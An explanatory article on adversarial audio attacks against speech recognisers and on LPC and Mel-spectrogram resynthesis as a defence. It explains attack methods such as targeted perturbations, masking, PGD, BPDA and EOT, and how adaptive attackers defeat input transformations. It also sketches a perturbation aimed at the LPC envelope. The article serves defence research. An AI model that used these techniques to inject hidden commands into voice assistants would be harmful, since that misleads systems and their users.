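# Speech resynthesis from linear predictive coding and Mel spectrograms as a defence against adversarial audio

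## Adversarial audio and defences that transform the input

Adversarial audio is sound altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model produces the wrong output while a human listener hears more or less the same thing as before. The best-studied targets are automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, which convert speech to text and form the front end of voice assistants. An attacker can add faint, computed noise to a recording of an ordinary sentence so that the recogniser outputs a command nobody spoke.

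Some defences transform the audio before it reaches the speech recogniser and leave the recogniser unchanged. The simpler transformations round off the samples, lower the sampling rate or reduce the high frequencies. Resynthesis instead reduces the speech to a compact description and builds a new waveform from it. The description may be linear predictive coding (LPC), which represents each short stretch of speech by a filter that predicts each sample from earlier ones, or a Mel spectrogram, which records sound energy over time in frequency bands spaced roughly as hearing resolves pitch. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) compared both kinds of resynthesis with the simpler transformations and reported that resynthesis held up better against an attacker who knows about the defence. The strength of this evidence depends on what the attacks do and how researchers score them.

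### From waveform to text

Digital speech is a list of numbers called samples. Most papers on audio attacks use 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit whole number from −32,768 to 32,767.

DeepSpeech, a recogniser targeted by several early attacks, follows the usual pipeline. It cuts the waveform into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into acoustic features, here the Mel-frequency cepstrum, a short set of numbers summarising how energy spreads across frequency bands. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then assigns each frame a probability for every letter, for the space and for a "blank". Finally, a decoder searches for the text that best fits those probabilities, merging repeated letters and then dropping blanks (–), so that "h h e – l – l o" becomes "hello". Lingvo, Google's recogniser, also starts from frequency-band features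 but generates the text with a separate decoder network. Some other recognisers learn their own features from the raw waveform instead of using a fixed feature stage.

Every stage of such a pipeline before the final search for text is differentiable, so anyone who holds the model's parameters can compute how a tiny change in each audio sample would raise or lower the model's error on a given sentence. An attack keeps the model fixed and uses these gradients to adjust the audio, rather than using them to adjust the model as in training.

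### The size of a perturbation

Write x for the clean audio and δ for the adversarial perturbation, so that the model receives x + δ. The attacker usually accepts a limit on the largest change to any single sample, the L-infinity norm:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

With ε = 100 on the 16-bit scale, an attack may change every sample by up to 100 steps. In a targeted attack, δ must make the model output a phrase the attacker chose, while in an untargeted attack it only has to cause errors in the transcript.

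A limit of 100 steps means little without knowing how loud the speech is. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, therefore compared peaks on a decibel scale:

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x)

The result is negative when the perturbation is quieter than the speech, and a lower number means a quieter perturbation. A tenfold drop in amplitude is 20 dB, and a halving is about 6 dB. Hussain and colleagues' figures imply a typical speech peak a little under 15,000. A change of 81 is about 0.5% of that peak, or −45 dB, and a change of 500 is about 3.4%, or −29 dB. Carlini and Wagner describe −31 dB as roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room.

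That comparison makes the attack seem somewhat harder to notice than it is. The measure uses only the loudest sample, so it doesn't account for how long the noise lasts or which frequencies it occupies, both of which affect whether people notice it.

### The attacks that recur

Before 2018, most targeted attacks on speech recognisers either synthesised new sounds, which listeners heard as noise, or changed the transcript to a phrase that sounded much like the original. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) showed in *Did you hear that?* that an attacker who didn't know a speech classification model's parameters could add a small amount of background noise and make the model return a chosen wrong label in 87% of attempts.

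Carlini and Wagner extended targeted attacks to whole sentences. They took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, picked ten wrong transcripts at random for each, and made DeepSpeech output all of them exactly, with a mean perturbation of −31 dB. They also made it transcribe classical music as speech, with perturbations of about −20 dB, and transcribe speech as nothing, with perturbations below −45 dB. Each example took around an hour to compute on one graphics card.

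These perturbations were brittle. Random noise too faint to affect the transcription of normal speech destroyed them, as did playing them through a loudspeaker. Defences that transform the input rely on this brittleness. But in the same paper, Carlini and Wagner accounted for the disturbance when computing the perturbations, and produced some that survived random noise by being roughly 10 dB louder and others that survived MP3 compression by being roughly 15 dB louder. An increase of 15 dB multiplies the amplitude by more than five. The transformations therefore made the attack louder but did not prevent it, and most of the dispute over resynthesis is about how much louder it forces the attack to be.

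The next step was to hide the noise from listeners. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) did this with auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Its imperceptible attack first finds a small perturbation that fools Lingvo, then removes the limit on peak size and shapes the perturbation so that the speech masks it. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 test sentences. Listeners reported noise in 23% of these examples, compared with 19% of clean clips and 66% of examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When they could compare an example with the original, they still identified the altered clip 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The result for the older attack is a good reason not to treat a figure like −31 dB as inaudible, and the imperceptible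 attack shows that a perturbation with a larger peak can be harder to hear.

Qin and colleagues designed their robust attack to work when played in a room. They computed the perturbation over many randomly simulated rooms, then tested it in 100 other simulated rooms. More than 60% of the attacks succeeded there, while the imperceptible attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack never did. However, listeners heard noise in all of the robust examples. A version that combined robustness with masking succeeded about half the time, and listeners heard noise in 83% of its examples. Qin and colleagues did not play these examples through a real loudspeaker, so they showed robustness only to simulated echo.

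All of these attacks require a new computation for every recording. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) removed that requirement, but its attack cannot choose the phrase that is transcribed. It computed a single noise signal of about nine seconds that garbles the transcript when added to almost any speech. An attack counted as successful if the number of character edits exceeded half the length of the original transcript. The signal succeeded on 56% of unseen recordings with a limit of 100 steps, and on 88% with a limit of 400 (about −30 dB). It also partly carried over to a recogniser it had not been computed on, with a success rate of 63% at the 400 limit but only 27% at 150. The same research group later built WaveGuard.

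Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general attack method that comes from work on images. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that most worsens the model's output (or most favours the target), trims the result back inside the permitted limit, and repeats. Madry and colleagues made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the benchmark attack for evaluating defences. PGD also works on speech, though better against some recognisers than others. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues ran just seven steps with a limit of 0.01, presumably on waveforms scaled from −1 to 1, which would be about 330 on the 16-bit scale. The share of words wrong rose from 11% to 98% for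 DeepSpeech 2 and from 4% to 23% for a newer Transformer-based recogniser.

### Two ways to use a transformation

Let C(x) be the transcript that the model produces from audio x, and let g be the transformation. A defender can use g in two ways, which have quite different requirements.

In purification, the model transcribes only g(x), and that transcript is the system's output, so g must destroy the perturbation while keeping the words recognisable. In detection, the model transcribes both x and g(x), and the system raises an alarm if the transcripts differ by more than some threshold. WaveGuard is a detector based on the assumption that mild distortion leaves the transcript of clean speech intact but substantially changes the transcript of adversarial audio.

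Suppose the speaker said "call me back", the attack makes the model output "open the door", and after the transformation the model outputs "cull ne bag". The transformation purifies the audio poorly, since the user gets gibberish, but it is enough to detect the attack, because the transcripts before and after it have almost nothing in common. Detection therefore works with a much rougher transformation g than purification does. It is also harder for an attacker who knows about it to beat, because both x + δ and g(x + δ) must transcribe as the target phrase, while beating purification requires this only of g(x + δ).

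Detecting an attack does not recover the original command. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021), on speaker recognition, points out that rejecting suspicious input is itself a form of denial of service. An attacker who only wants to stop a voice assistant from working could do so by setting off the detector every time.

### How to score an attack or a defence

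The character error rate (CER) is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one transcript into another, divided by a length. The word error rate (WER) is the same count for whole words, divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. If the model outputs "test sentense" for "test sentence", one of the 13 characters is wrong, so the CER is 0.08, and one of the two words is wrong, so the WER is 50%.

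The length used to normalise CER varies between papers. Neekhara and colleagues divide by the length of the original transcript, so a long garbled transcript can score above 1, and their mean CER reaches 1.11. Hussain and colleagues divide by the length of the longer transcript, which caps the score at 1. CER figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, although the papers share several authors.

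How to interpret WER depends on the reference transcript, and Żelasko and colleagues distinguish three versions. Clean WER compares the output on unattacked audio with the true words, and shows how much the defence reduces accuracy in normal use. Ground-truth WER compares the output under attack with the true words. Target WER compares the output under attack with the attacker's phrase, so a higher number is better for the defender. Under Qin and colleagues' imperceptible attack, an undefended DeepSpeech 2 had a ground-truth WER of 102% and a target WER of 5%, meaning that the attacker's phrase had almost entirely replaced the speaker's words. A defence that raises target WER to 100% has blocked the command, but it may not have recovered what the speaker said.

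A detector's results depend on where the defender sets the alarm threshold, so the usual measure for detectors is the area under the detection curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean clips wrongly flagged, over all thresholds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked clip gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. It can fall below 0.5 if an attacker makes the two transcripts agree better than they do for ordinary speech.

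AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Almost everything a voice assistant hears is legitimate, so with 10,000 legitimate commands a day, even a 1% false-alarm rate means 100 wrongful refusals. Hussain and colleagues also argue that, for user-facing systems, the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate near zero matters more than AUC.

### What the attacker knows

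A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit audio and look at the output, or builds the attack on a different model and hopes it transfers. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the recogniser's parameters but not those of the defence.

Whether an attacker knows about the defence is separate from whether they know the model. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker targets the model alone, without knowing about the defence. In an adaptive attack, they target the model and the defence together. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because a paper can truthfully report success against "white-box attacks" when the attacker knew every parameter of the recogniser but didn't know that a transformation was applied to its input. Carlini and Wagner's original attack is an example when it is used against a system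 with a defence added later.

Researchers who develop attacks consider non-adaptive results nearly worthless as evidence of security. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that anyone proposing a defence must try to break it with an adaptive attack. Joshi and colleagues left non-adaptive attacks out of their study because testing with them makes a defence look stronger than it is. That seems a little too strict, since a defence that fails this easier test can be discarded with little effort. But passing it shows only that current perturbations are brittle, which Carlini and Wagner had already reported.

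### Why the image defences failed

An adaptive attacker wants gradients through both the transformation g and the model. Many transformations seem to prevent this. Rounding, for example, has no useful gradient, and a random transformation has a different one on each run. Attackers have standard methods for dealing with both problems.

Attackers can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) when g has no usable gradient. They run the real g on the forward pass, then use the gradient of a similar, smoother function on the backward pass. If g(x) is close to x, that function can be the identity, which means ignoring g when computing the gradient.

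Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness by sampling many versions of the transformation and following their average gradient, so that the perturbation works across all of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for images and physical objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

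Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used both techniques to test nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on obstructing gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One of the broken defences was a set of image transformations that closely resemble the simple audio ones, including reduced bit depth, JPEG compression, and random cropping and rescaling. The strongest transformations in that set had kept accuracy above 60% in their designers' tests, but BPDA and EOT reduced it to zero with no increase in the permitted perturbation. The transformations had made adversarial images harder to find by the usual search but had not eliminated them.

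Hussain and colleagues argue that this verdict on image defences does not necessarily carry over to speech. For a targeted speech attack to succeed, a whole sequence of characters must survive the transformation across successive frames, rather than the single wrong label an image attack needs. This is a fair reason to expect speech attacks to be harder, though Carlini and Wagner had already made full phrases survive MP3 compression by treating its gradient as that of the identity function.

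The better reason to look at resynthesis separately is that this shortcut requires a transform's output to be close to its input. The identity can stand in for compression and rounding because they meet that condition. A waveform rebuilt from LPC coefficients and fresh random noise can carry the same words as the original yet differ from it at nearly every sample.

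## How linear predictive coding rebuilds speech

People speak by making a raw sound with the vocal folds, or at a narrow gap in the mouth, and shaping it with the throat, tongue and lips into a particular vowel or consonant. LPC describes the shaping separately from the raw sound, so a defence can keep the shaping and substitute its own raw sound. This can replace nearly every sample of a recording and still keep the words.

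### The source-filter model

When a speaker says "ah" and then "ee" on the same note, the vocal folds open and close perhaps 100 or 200 times a second for both vowels, releasing a puff of air each time. The tongue and jaw move between the vowels, which changes the frequencies at which the vocal tract resonates. These resonances, called formants, largely determine which vowel a listener hears. If the speaker holds "ah" and raises the pitch, the puffs come faster but the formants stay roughly the same.

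The source-filter model treats the two parts as independent. An excitation e(n) stands for the raw sound, a filter h(n) stands for the vocal tract, and the speech is their convolution:

x(n) = h(n) * e(n)

Each sample of the excitation triggers a response from the filter, and the overlapping responses add up to the speech. In *Linear Prediction*, the classic tutorial on the method, Makhoul (1975) uses a regular train of pulses as the excitation for voiced sounds such as vowels and nasals, and random noise for sounds such as "f", "s" and "sh". Sounds such as "z" need a mixture of the two. Pulses and noise both have a flat spectral envelope, with roughly equal energy across the frequency range, so in this model all the broad peaks and dips in the spectrum of speech come from the filter.

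According to the textbook chapter *Speech Signal Representations*, the identity of a speech sound depends mostly on the filter, whether a person or a machine is classifying it. If so, words should stay recognisable when the excitation changes.

The split between source and filter is only approximate. Real vocal folds don't produce perfect pulses, and Aalto University's *Linear prediction*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that the estimated filter also picks up features of how the vocal folds vibrate and how sound leaves the lips. This matters little for a defence, which only needs the filter to hold enough information for recognition.

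### Finding the filter by prediction

A recording contains only x(n), so LPC has to estimate the filter from the speech itself. It uses the fact that a resonating tube produces a smooth, ringing sound in which each sample is partly predictable from the samples just before it:

x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + aₚx(n−p) + e(n)

The number p is the order of the model, and the coefficients a₁ to aₚ define the filter. Makhoul writes these coefficients with the opposite sign. The residual e(n) is the part of the signal that the filter doesn't predict, and it serves as the estimate of the excitation. Because the vocal tract keeps moving, the analysis treats it as fixed only within a short window, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds according to Virtual Labs' *Linear Prediction Analysis of Speech*.

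The best coefficients are those that make the total squared residual, Σ e(n)², as small as possible. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative with respect to each coefficient to zero gives p equations in p unknowns:

a₁R(i−1) + a₂R(i−2) + … + aₚR(i−p) = R(i), for i = 1, …, p

R(i) is the autocorrelation of the windowed speech at lag i, which is the sum of x(n)·x(n+i) over the window. It measures how closely the signal resembles a copy of itself shifted by i samples, and R(−i) equals R(i). The power left in the residual is

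E = R(0) − a₁R(1) − … − aₚR(p)

A general-purpose solver needs about p³/3 multiplications and divisions for such a system. These equations have a special structure, since the entry in row i and column k depends only on the difference between i and k, and the Levinson-Durbin algorithm uses this to solve them in about p² operations. It starts with a predictor of order 0, whose residual power is E₀ = R(0), and raises the order one step at a time. At step i it computes

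kᵢ = [R(i) − a₁R(i−1) − … − aᵢ₋₁R(1)] / Eᵢ₋₁

The numerator is the correlation at lag i that the current predictor does not account for. The algorithm then sets the new coefficient aᵢ to kᵢ, replaces each earlier coefficient aⱼ with aⱼ − kᵢaᵢ₋ⱼ, and reduces the residual power to Eᵢ = (1 − kᵢ²)Eᵢ₋₁.

The numbers kᵢ, called reflection coefficients, also show whether the filter is stable. If every one lies strictly between −1 and 1, the filter's response to a pulse dies away. Otherwise the rebuilt speech could grow without limit. Makhoul notes that the autocorrelation method guarantees stability, rounding errors aside, but that the related covariance method, which fits the samples in the window without tapering them to zero at the edges, does not.

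The same calculation can be described in terms of frequency. Let P(ω) be the power spectrum of the speech and P̂(ω) that of the model. Makhoul shows that least squares gives the filter that minimises the average of P(ω)/P̂(ω) over all frequencies. Because this is a ratio, the model fits quiet parts of the spectrum about as well as loud ones. Within any small region, though, the ratio penalises a model more for falling below the speech than for rising above it, so the fitted curve follows the peaks and passes over the gaps between them. This curve is the spectral envelope, which shows the formants but not the separate harmonics, the closely spaced peaks that voiced speech has at multiples of its pitch.

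### An order-2 example

Suppose a window of speech has autocorrelations R(0) = 1, R(1) = 0.8 and R(2) = 0.5. Neighbouring samples are strongly correlated, and samples two apart are less so.

In the first step, k₁ = 0.8/1 = 0.8. The best predictor that uses only the previous sample multiplies it by 0.8, which leaves a residual power of (1 − 0.64) × 1 = 0.36.

In the second step, the order-1 predictor implies a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 at lag 2, but the measured value is 0.5. So k₂ = (0.5 − 0.64)/0.36 = −0.389, and this becomes a₂. The first coefficient changes to 0.8 + 0.389 × 0.8 = 1.111, and the residual power falls to 0.306. The finished model is

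x(n) = 1.111·x(n−1) − 0.389·x(n−2) + e(n)

Both reflection coefficients are between −1 and 1, so the filter is stable. The filter accounts for about 69% of the signal's power, and the rest is in the residual, e(n).

Adding white noise of power 0.001, 30 dB below the speech, changes only R(0) on average, from 1 to 1.001, because white noise has no correlation with the speech or with shifted copies of itself. Solving again gives a₁ = 1.107 and a₂ = −0.385. The noise alters every sample of the waveform but changes each coefficient by only about 0.004.

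An adversarial perturbation can change the autocorrelation much more than the white noise did, because it can be correlated with the speech. For a perturbation δ, the autocorrelation of x + δ includes cross terms between x and δ as well as the autocorrelation of δ itself. With speech of power 1 and a perturbation of power 0.001, those cross terms can reach 2√0.001, or about 0.063, roughly sixty times the change that the white noise made to R(0).

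An attacker could exploit this by making δ a faint, filtered copy of the speech. Suppose the speech follows the order-2 model exactly, and the attacker uses δ to raise the amplitude of the very highest frequencies by about a quarter while leaving the low ones almost unchanged. Since this speech has little energy at high frequencies, the total power of δ is only 0.001. But R(1) falls from 0.800 to about 0.784, and the coefficients move to roughly 1.015 and −0.295, about 25 times as far as white noise of the same power moved them. A test showing that LPC withstands random noise therefore shows very little about how it would withstand a perturbation aimed at the envelope.

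Real speech can be more sensitive than this example, even to white noise. Makhoul shows that the equations become harder to solve accurately as the spectrum's dynamic range (the ratio of its highest point to its lowest) grows. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the autocorrelation matrix measures this difficulty. It is 9 in the order-2 example but can approach 10,000 for a spectrum with a range of 40 dB. In such a spectrum, faint noise fills in the deepest parts, and the coefficients shift to fit the change. Engineers sometimes add a small fraction of a percent to R(0) to steady the calculation, which has the same effect on the equations as adding white noise.

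### WaveGuard's version

LPC analysis by itself discards nothing. If the original residual e(n) is passed back through the filter, it adds each prediction error to its predicted sample and restores the original speech, including any adversarial perturbation. The defensive effect of LPC therefore comes from replacing the residual.

Hussain and colleagues apply the method to audio sampled at 16,000 samples per second, in these steps:

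1. They cut the waveform into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), each overlapping the next by 12.5 milliseconds, so a new window starts every 200 samples.
2. For each window they estimate the filter coefficients by least squares, 20 of them in the main experiments.
3. They discard the residual and generate random noise to take its place, for voiced and unvoiced sounds alike.
4. They pass the noise through the window's filter, which gives it the spectral envelope of the original speech.
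5. They add the overlapping windows together to form the new waveform.

With 80 windows a second and 20 coefficients in each, 1,600 numbers replace 16,000 samples. Each window also needs a gain to set its loudness, which adds another 80 numbers a second. Makhoul derives a gain equal to the square root of the residual power E, which gives the rebuilt window the same average energy as the original. Hussain and colleagues do not specify how they scale the noise. They fix the seed of the random number generator, so the same recording always produces the same output, and an attacker who knows the seed can reproduce the noise.

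The autocorrelation equations make it possible to say exactly what can get through. An order-20 filter and its gain depend only on R(0) to R(20), or 21 numbers per window. Two windows that share those 21 numbers produce identical rebuilt speech when the noise is the same, however different their waveforms are. If a perturbation leaves the 21 numbers unchanged in every window, it vanishes completely from the output. (The regression that Hussain and colleagues describe may handle the edges of each window slightly differently, which would make this approximate for their version.)

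That removes most of an attacker's freedom, but some remains. English speech runs at about 15 letters a second, and the attacker can still adjust 1,600 numbers a second, far more than it takes to spell out a different sentence. Hussain and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to get past LPC has to alter the filter coefficients, and so has to modify the phonetic information in the speech. The way LPC rebuilds speech does force the attacker to alter the coefficients. It is less certain that this modifies the phonetic information, because a recogniser may respond to changes in the envelope that a listener would put down to a slightly brighter microphone. Measuring how loud such a perturbation must be requires experiments in which the attacker computes gradients through the LPC step.

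### What the rebuilt speech loses

The rebuilt speech has no pitch because noise replaces the residual, which contains the pitch. A voice at 100 Hz repeats every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, but an order-20 filter predicts from only the last 20 samples, or 1.25 milliseconds, which is too short to represent the repetition. The harmonics disappear too, because they are the same repetition seen in the spectrum.

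The rebuilt speech also loses the difference between voiced and unvoiced sounds, because noise now drives every window. It loses the original phase, which is the timing of each frequency component relative to the others. Its phase comes from the noise and the filter instead, so the new waveform doesn't line up with the old one sample by sample. The noise also adds some roughness, because its spectrum is flat only on average. Within a single 25-millisecond window, some frequencies are by chance much stronger than others.

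Speech rebuilt by LPC with noise excitation sounds like whispering. When people whisper, their vocal folds stop vibrating and turbulent breath excites the vocal tract instead, while the tongue and lips move much as usual. LPC likewise replaces the vibration of the vocal folds with noise. People understand whispers, and a speech recogniser can sometimes transcribe the rebuilt speech too. In one of Hussain and colleagues' examples, DeepSpeech transcribed "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about" identically before and after the LPC step.

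Noise excitation makes some words harder to recognise than others. "Bat" and "pat" differ partly in when the vocal folds start to vibrate, so with a noise-excited version the recogniser must rely on weaker cues or on the rest of the sentence. In Mandarin and other tonal languages, pitch distinguishes words that are otherwise alike, so discarding it should reduce accuracy more than it does in English. Hussain and colleagues tested only English recordings.

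LPC also estimates the envelope less accurately for high-pitched voices, because their harmonics are far apart and sample it at only a few points. Makhoul drove a known 14th-order filter with regular pulses and tried to recover it by LPC. At a pitch of 312 Hz, the recovered resonances moved noticeably towards the nearest harmonics, and the error was smaller at 156 Hz. A defence built on LPC could therefore distort the words of children and other high-voiced speakers more, even without an attack.

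*Speech Analysis and Synthesis by Linear Prediction of the Speech Wave* (Atal and Hanauer, 1971) set out one of the first speech-synthesis systems to use LPC. It described speech by fifteen changing parameters: 12 predictor coefficients, the pitch period, a yes-or-no value for voicing, and the average level of the speech. The synthesiser used pulses for voiced sounds and white noise for the rest. WaveGuard has a more detailed filter, with 20 coefficients, but drops the pitch and voicing that the early systems kept. Restoring them would make the speech sound more natural and might help the recogniser. It would also give the attacker two more values to influence in each window, a small addition to the 20 coefficients.

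### Choosing the order

The order p controls how much detail the filter can represent. Each resonance takes two coefficients, so an order-20 filter can represent at most ten resonances.

The length of the vocal tract gives a rough estimate of how many coefficients a voice needs. A tube of length L, used as a model of the tract, has resonances spaced c/2L apart on average, where c is the speed of sound. With L = 17 cm and c = 350 metres per second (for warm breath), the spacing is about 1,030 Hz. Audio sampled at 16 kHz contains frequencies up to 8 kHz, which leaves room for nearly eight resonances, or about 16 coefficients at two coefficients each. Aalto University recommends a few more to cover the effects of the vocal folds and lips. Its rule is 1.25 coefficients per kilohertz of sampling rate, which gives 10 for telephone audio at 8 kHz and 20 for audio at 16 kHz.

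If the filter's order is too low, neighbouring formants merge and different vowels start to look alike. An order-4 filter, for example, has at most two resonances to cover everything up to 8 kHz.

Raising the order brings back detail that the defence is supposed to remove. Makhoul proves that, as the order p grows, the model's spectrum approaches the spectrum of the signal, which here is the speech plus the perturbation. For a 100 Hz voice, a filter with more than about 160 coefficients spans a whole pitch period and can start to represent separate harmonics. Noise excitation would still replace the phase, so even a very high order would not fully disable the defence.

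Makhoul describes a statistical method, due to Akaike, that chooses the order p by minimising log Vₚ + 2p/Nₑ. Here Vₚ is the share of the signal's power left in the residual, and Nₑ is the effective number of samples in the window. The first term falls as the predictor improves, and the second rises with each added coefficient. On one window of 200 samples, the minimum came at p = 10. Makhoul advises against treating the criterion as absolute, because it assumes uncorrelated noise excitation and a Gaussian distribution, and a given signal may have neither.

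Hussain and colleagues chose the order by how well it detected attacks. They tested a range of orders against Carlini and Wagner's attack and report that, for most of their transformations, detection worsened when compression was very weak or very strong. Weak compression leaves the perturbation working, while strong compression garbles clean speech as well, so the detector can't distinguish clean from adversarial audio. They settled on an order of 20, which matches the acoustic rule for 16 kHz. The agreement is reassuring, but they chose the order using an attack that wasn't adapted to the defence. A lower order might be better against an attacker who does adapt, because it would leave fewer coefficients to manipulate, though it would also make the words somewhat less intelligible.

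### How speech codecs use LPC differently

Many telephone and internet speech codecs, including AMR and Speex, also rely on LPC. They treat the excitation in nearly the opposite way from WaveGuard's LPC step, so passing audio through one of them does not do the same thing.

These codecs use code-excited linear prediction (CELP), which Aalto University calls the dominant method of speech coding. The encoder estimates a filter for each short frame, as in ordinary LPC. It then filters candidate excitations and picks the one whose output is closest to the original frame. One part of the excitation repeats the recent past at the pitch interval, which restores the voice's periodicity. The other part comes from a codebook, a fixed collection of short excitation patterns shared by the encoder and the decoder. The encoder transmits the filter, the pitch interval, the number of the best codebook entry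 and the gains. The decoder uses these to rebuild the excitation and filter it.

In *Predictive Coding of Speech Signals and Subjective Error Criteria*, Atal and Schroeder describe predictive coding methods in general as attempts to minimise the root-mean-square error in the coded signal. CELP encoders usually weight this error by how audible it is, allowing more error at frequencies where loud speech will mask it. The output still follows the original waveform far more closely than filtered random noise could.

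In WaveGuard's version, the perturbation δ can affect the output only through the filter and the gain, because the noise excitation does not depend on the input. In a CELP encoder, δ also affects the excitation, because the encoder chooses the one that best matches x + δ. It therefore preserves part of the perturbation along with the speech. How much it preserves depends largely on the bit rate, since more bits allow a closer match. At a low rate, the codebook is too coarse to reproduce a faint perturbation, and the coding error may still disrupt the attack.

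Because the codec's output stays close to its input, an attacker who knows about the codec can also try the shortcut that Carlini and Wagner used on MP3, which treats the codec as the identity function when computing gradients. Tests of Speex or AMR as defences therefore give little evidence about how well LPC with noise excitation would work, whether their results are weak or strong.

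## How a waveform is rebuilt from a Mel spectrogram

WaveGuard's other resynthesis method measures how much sound falls in each of 80 frequency bands over time, then builds a new waveform from those measurements. Extracting the Mel spectrogram itself loses information, whereas LPC analysis loses none until the defence discards the residual. The extraction drops the phase of every frequency component and merges neighbouring frequencies into bands, so Mel inversion has to estimate the phases and how the sound in each band was spread across frequencies.

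### From waveform to spectrogram

Extraction starts with the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts the waveform into overlapping frames and splits each frame into its frequency components. Masuyama, Ueno and Ono (2023), in *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency*, used a common setting for speech sampled at 16 kHz: frames of 1,024 samples, with a new frame every 256 samples. Each frame then lasts 64 milliseconds and the next one begins 16 milliseconds later. For frame t and frequency number k, the transform is

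X(k, t) = Σ w(n) · x(n + 256t) · e^(−2πikn/1024), summed over n = 0, …, 1023

The window w(n) fades the frame in and out so that its edges don't add false frequencies. Each X(k, t) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the component at k × 15.6 Hz, and its phase gives the point in the cycle where that component starts. For a real-valued signal, the upper half of the transform mirrors the lower half, which leaves 513 distinct frequencies, called bins, between 0 and 8 kHz.

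The next step keeps the magnitudes |X| and discards the phases. Different waveforms can have the same magnitudes, since flipping the sign of every sample leaves them unchanged. But because the frames overlap, every 256 new samples produce 513 magnitudes, about two per sample. In principle these usually determine the waveform up to that flip of sign, though finding it is hard. The Mel bands then reduce the 513 magnitudes to 80 numbers, less than a third of the number of new samples.

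### The Mel scale and the filter bank

The Mel scale comes from listening experiments in which people judged when tones were equally far apart in pitch. Stevens, Volkmann and Newman published it in 1937. A tone of 1,000 Hz has a value of 1,000 mels by definition, and a standard formula for the rest is

mel(f) = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The Mel scale is nearly linear at low frequencies and logarithmic at high ones. The range from 0 to 1,000 Hz spans 1,000 mels, while the range from 4,000 to 8,000 Hz spans only about 700.

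The Mel scale has several competing formulas. Donald Greenwood, a student of Stevens who had worked on the experiments in the 1950s, later argued that flaws in their design had biased the scale. A defence can tolerate such errors because it relies only on the scale's general shape, with finer resolution at low frequencies than at high ones. Other hearing research supports that shape. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) relates the Mel bands to the ear's critical bands, which model its limited frequency resolution and widen as frequency rises.

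The filter bank is a matrix M with one row for each band and one column for each bin, and it turns the 513 magnitudes of a frame into 80 weighted sums:

m = M|X|

The weights in each row form a triangle that rises from zero at the centre of the band below to a peak at the band's own centre, then falls back to zero at the centre of the band above. If the 80 bands cover 0 to 8 kHz, their centres are about 22 Hz apart at the bottom and about 265 Hz apart at the top. The narrowest bands cover two or three bins and the widest cover more than 30.

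This spacing preserves some of the speaker's pitch. Below 1 kHz, the bands are close enough to separate the harmonics of a 100 Hz voice, but above about 2.5 kHz they are more than 100 Hz apart and the harmonics merge. LPC with noise excitation loses the pitch entirely. The Mel spectrogram also holds more numbers than LPC, about 5,000 per second at these settings compared with 1,680, but that is still less than a third of the original 16,000 samples.

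Finally, extraction takes the logarithm of the value in each band, because people hear loudness roughly in ratios. Inversion begins by exponentiating, which cancels the logarithm exactly. The logarithm therefore affects the defence only if the software also clips very quiet or very loud values, which Hussain and colleagues describe as optional.

### What the bands leave undetermined

After exponentiation, inversion has to recover each frame's 513 magnitudes from 80 sums. These sums give 80 linear equations in 513 unknowns, so they leave at least 513 − 80 = 433 dimensions of the magnitudes undetermined. The phases are also missing.

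Different sets of magnitudes can produce the same Mel band value, so the original magnitudes cannot be recovered from that value alone. Suppose a band covers three frequency bins with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Magnitudes of (2, 4, 2) give 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and magnitudes of (2.4, 3.6, 2.4) give 1.2 + 3.6 + 1.2 = 6.

The usual choice is the pseudoinverse M⁺, which returns the solution with the smallest sum of squares. For this band it multiplies 6 by (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) and returns (2, 4, 2) in both cases. It would return the same answer for a single sharp harmonic, (0, 6, 0), and for two harmonics with a gap between them, (6, 0, 6), replacing the gap with a peak.

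In a real filter bank the bands overlap, which reduces this freedom. Suppose there is a fourth bin, holding 2, and a second band with weights 0.5, 1 and 0.5 on bins two to four. The second band sums to 5 for the first set of magnitudes and 5.2 for the second, so it distinguishes them. A change now leaves both sums the same only if the fourth bin compensates, as in the alternating pattern (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4). Four bins and two bands leave two free dimensions, whereas one band would leave three. The figure of 433 already accounts for this, because it includes every band as a separate constraint.

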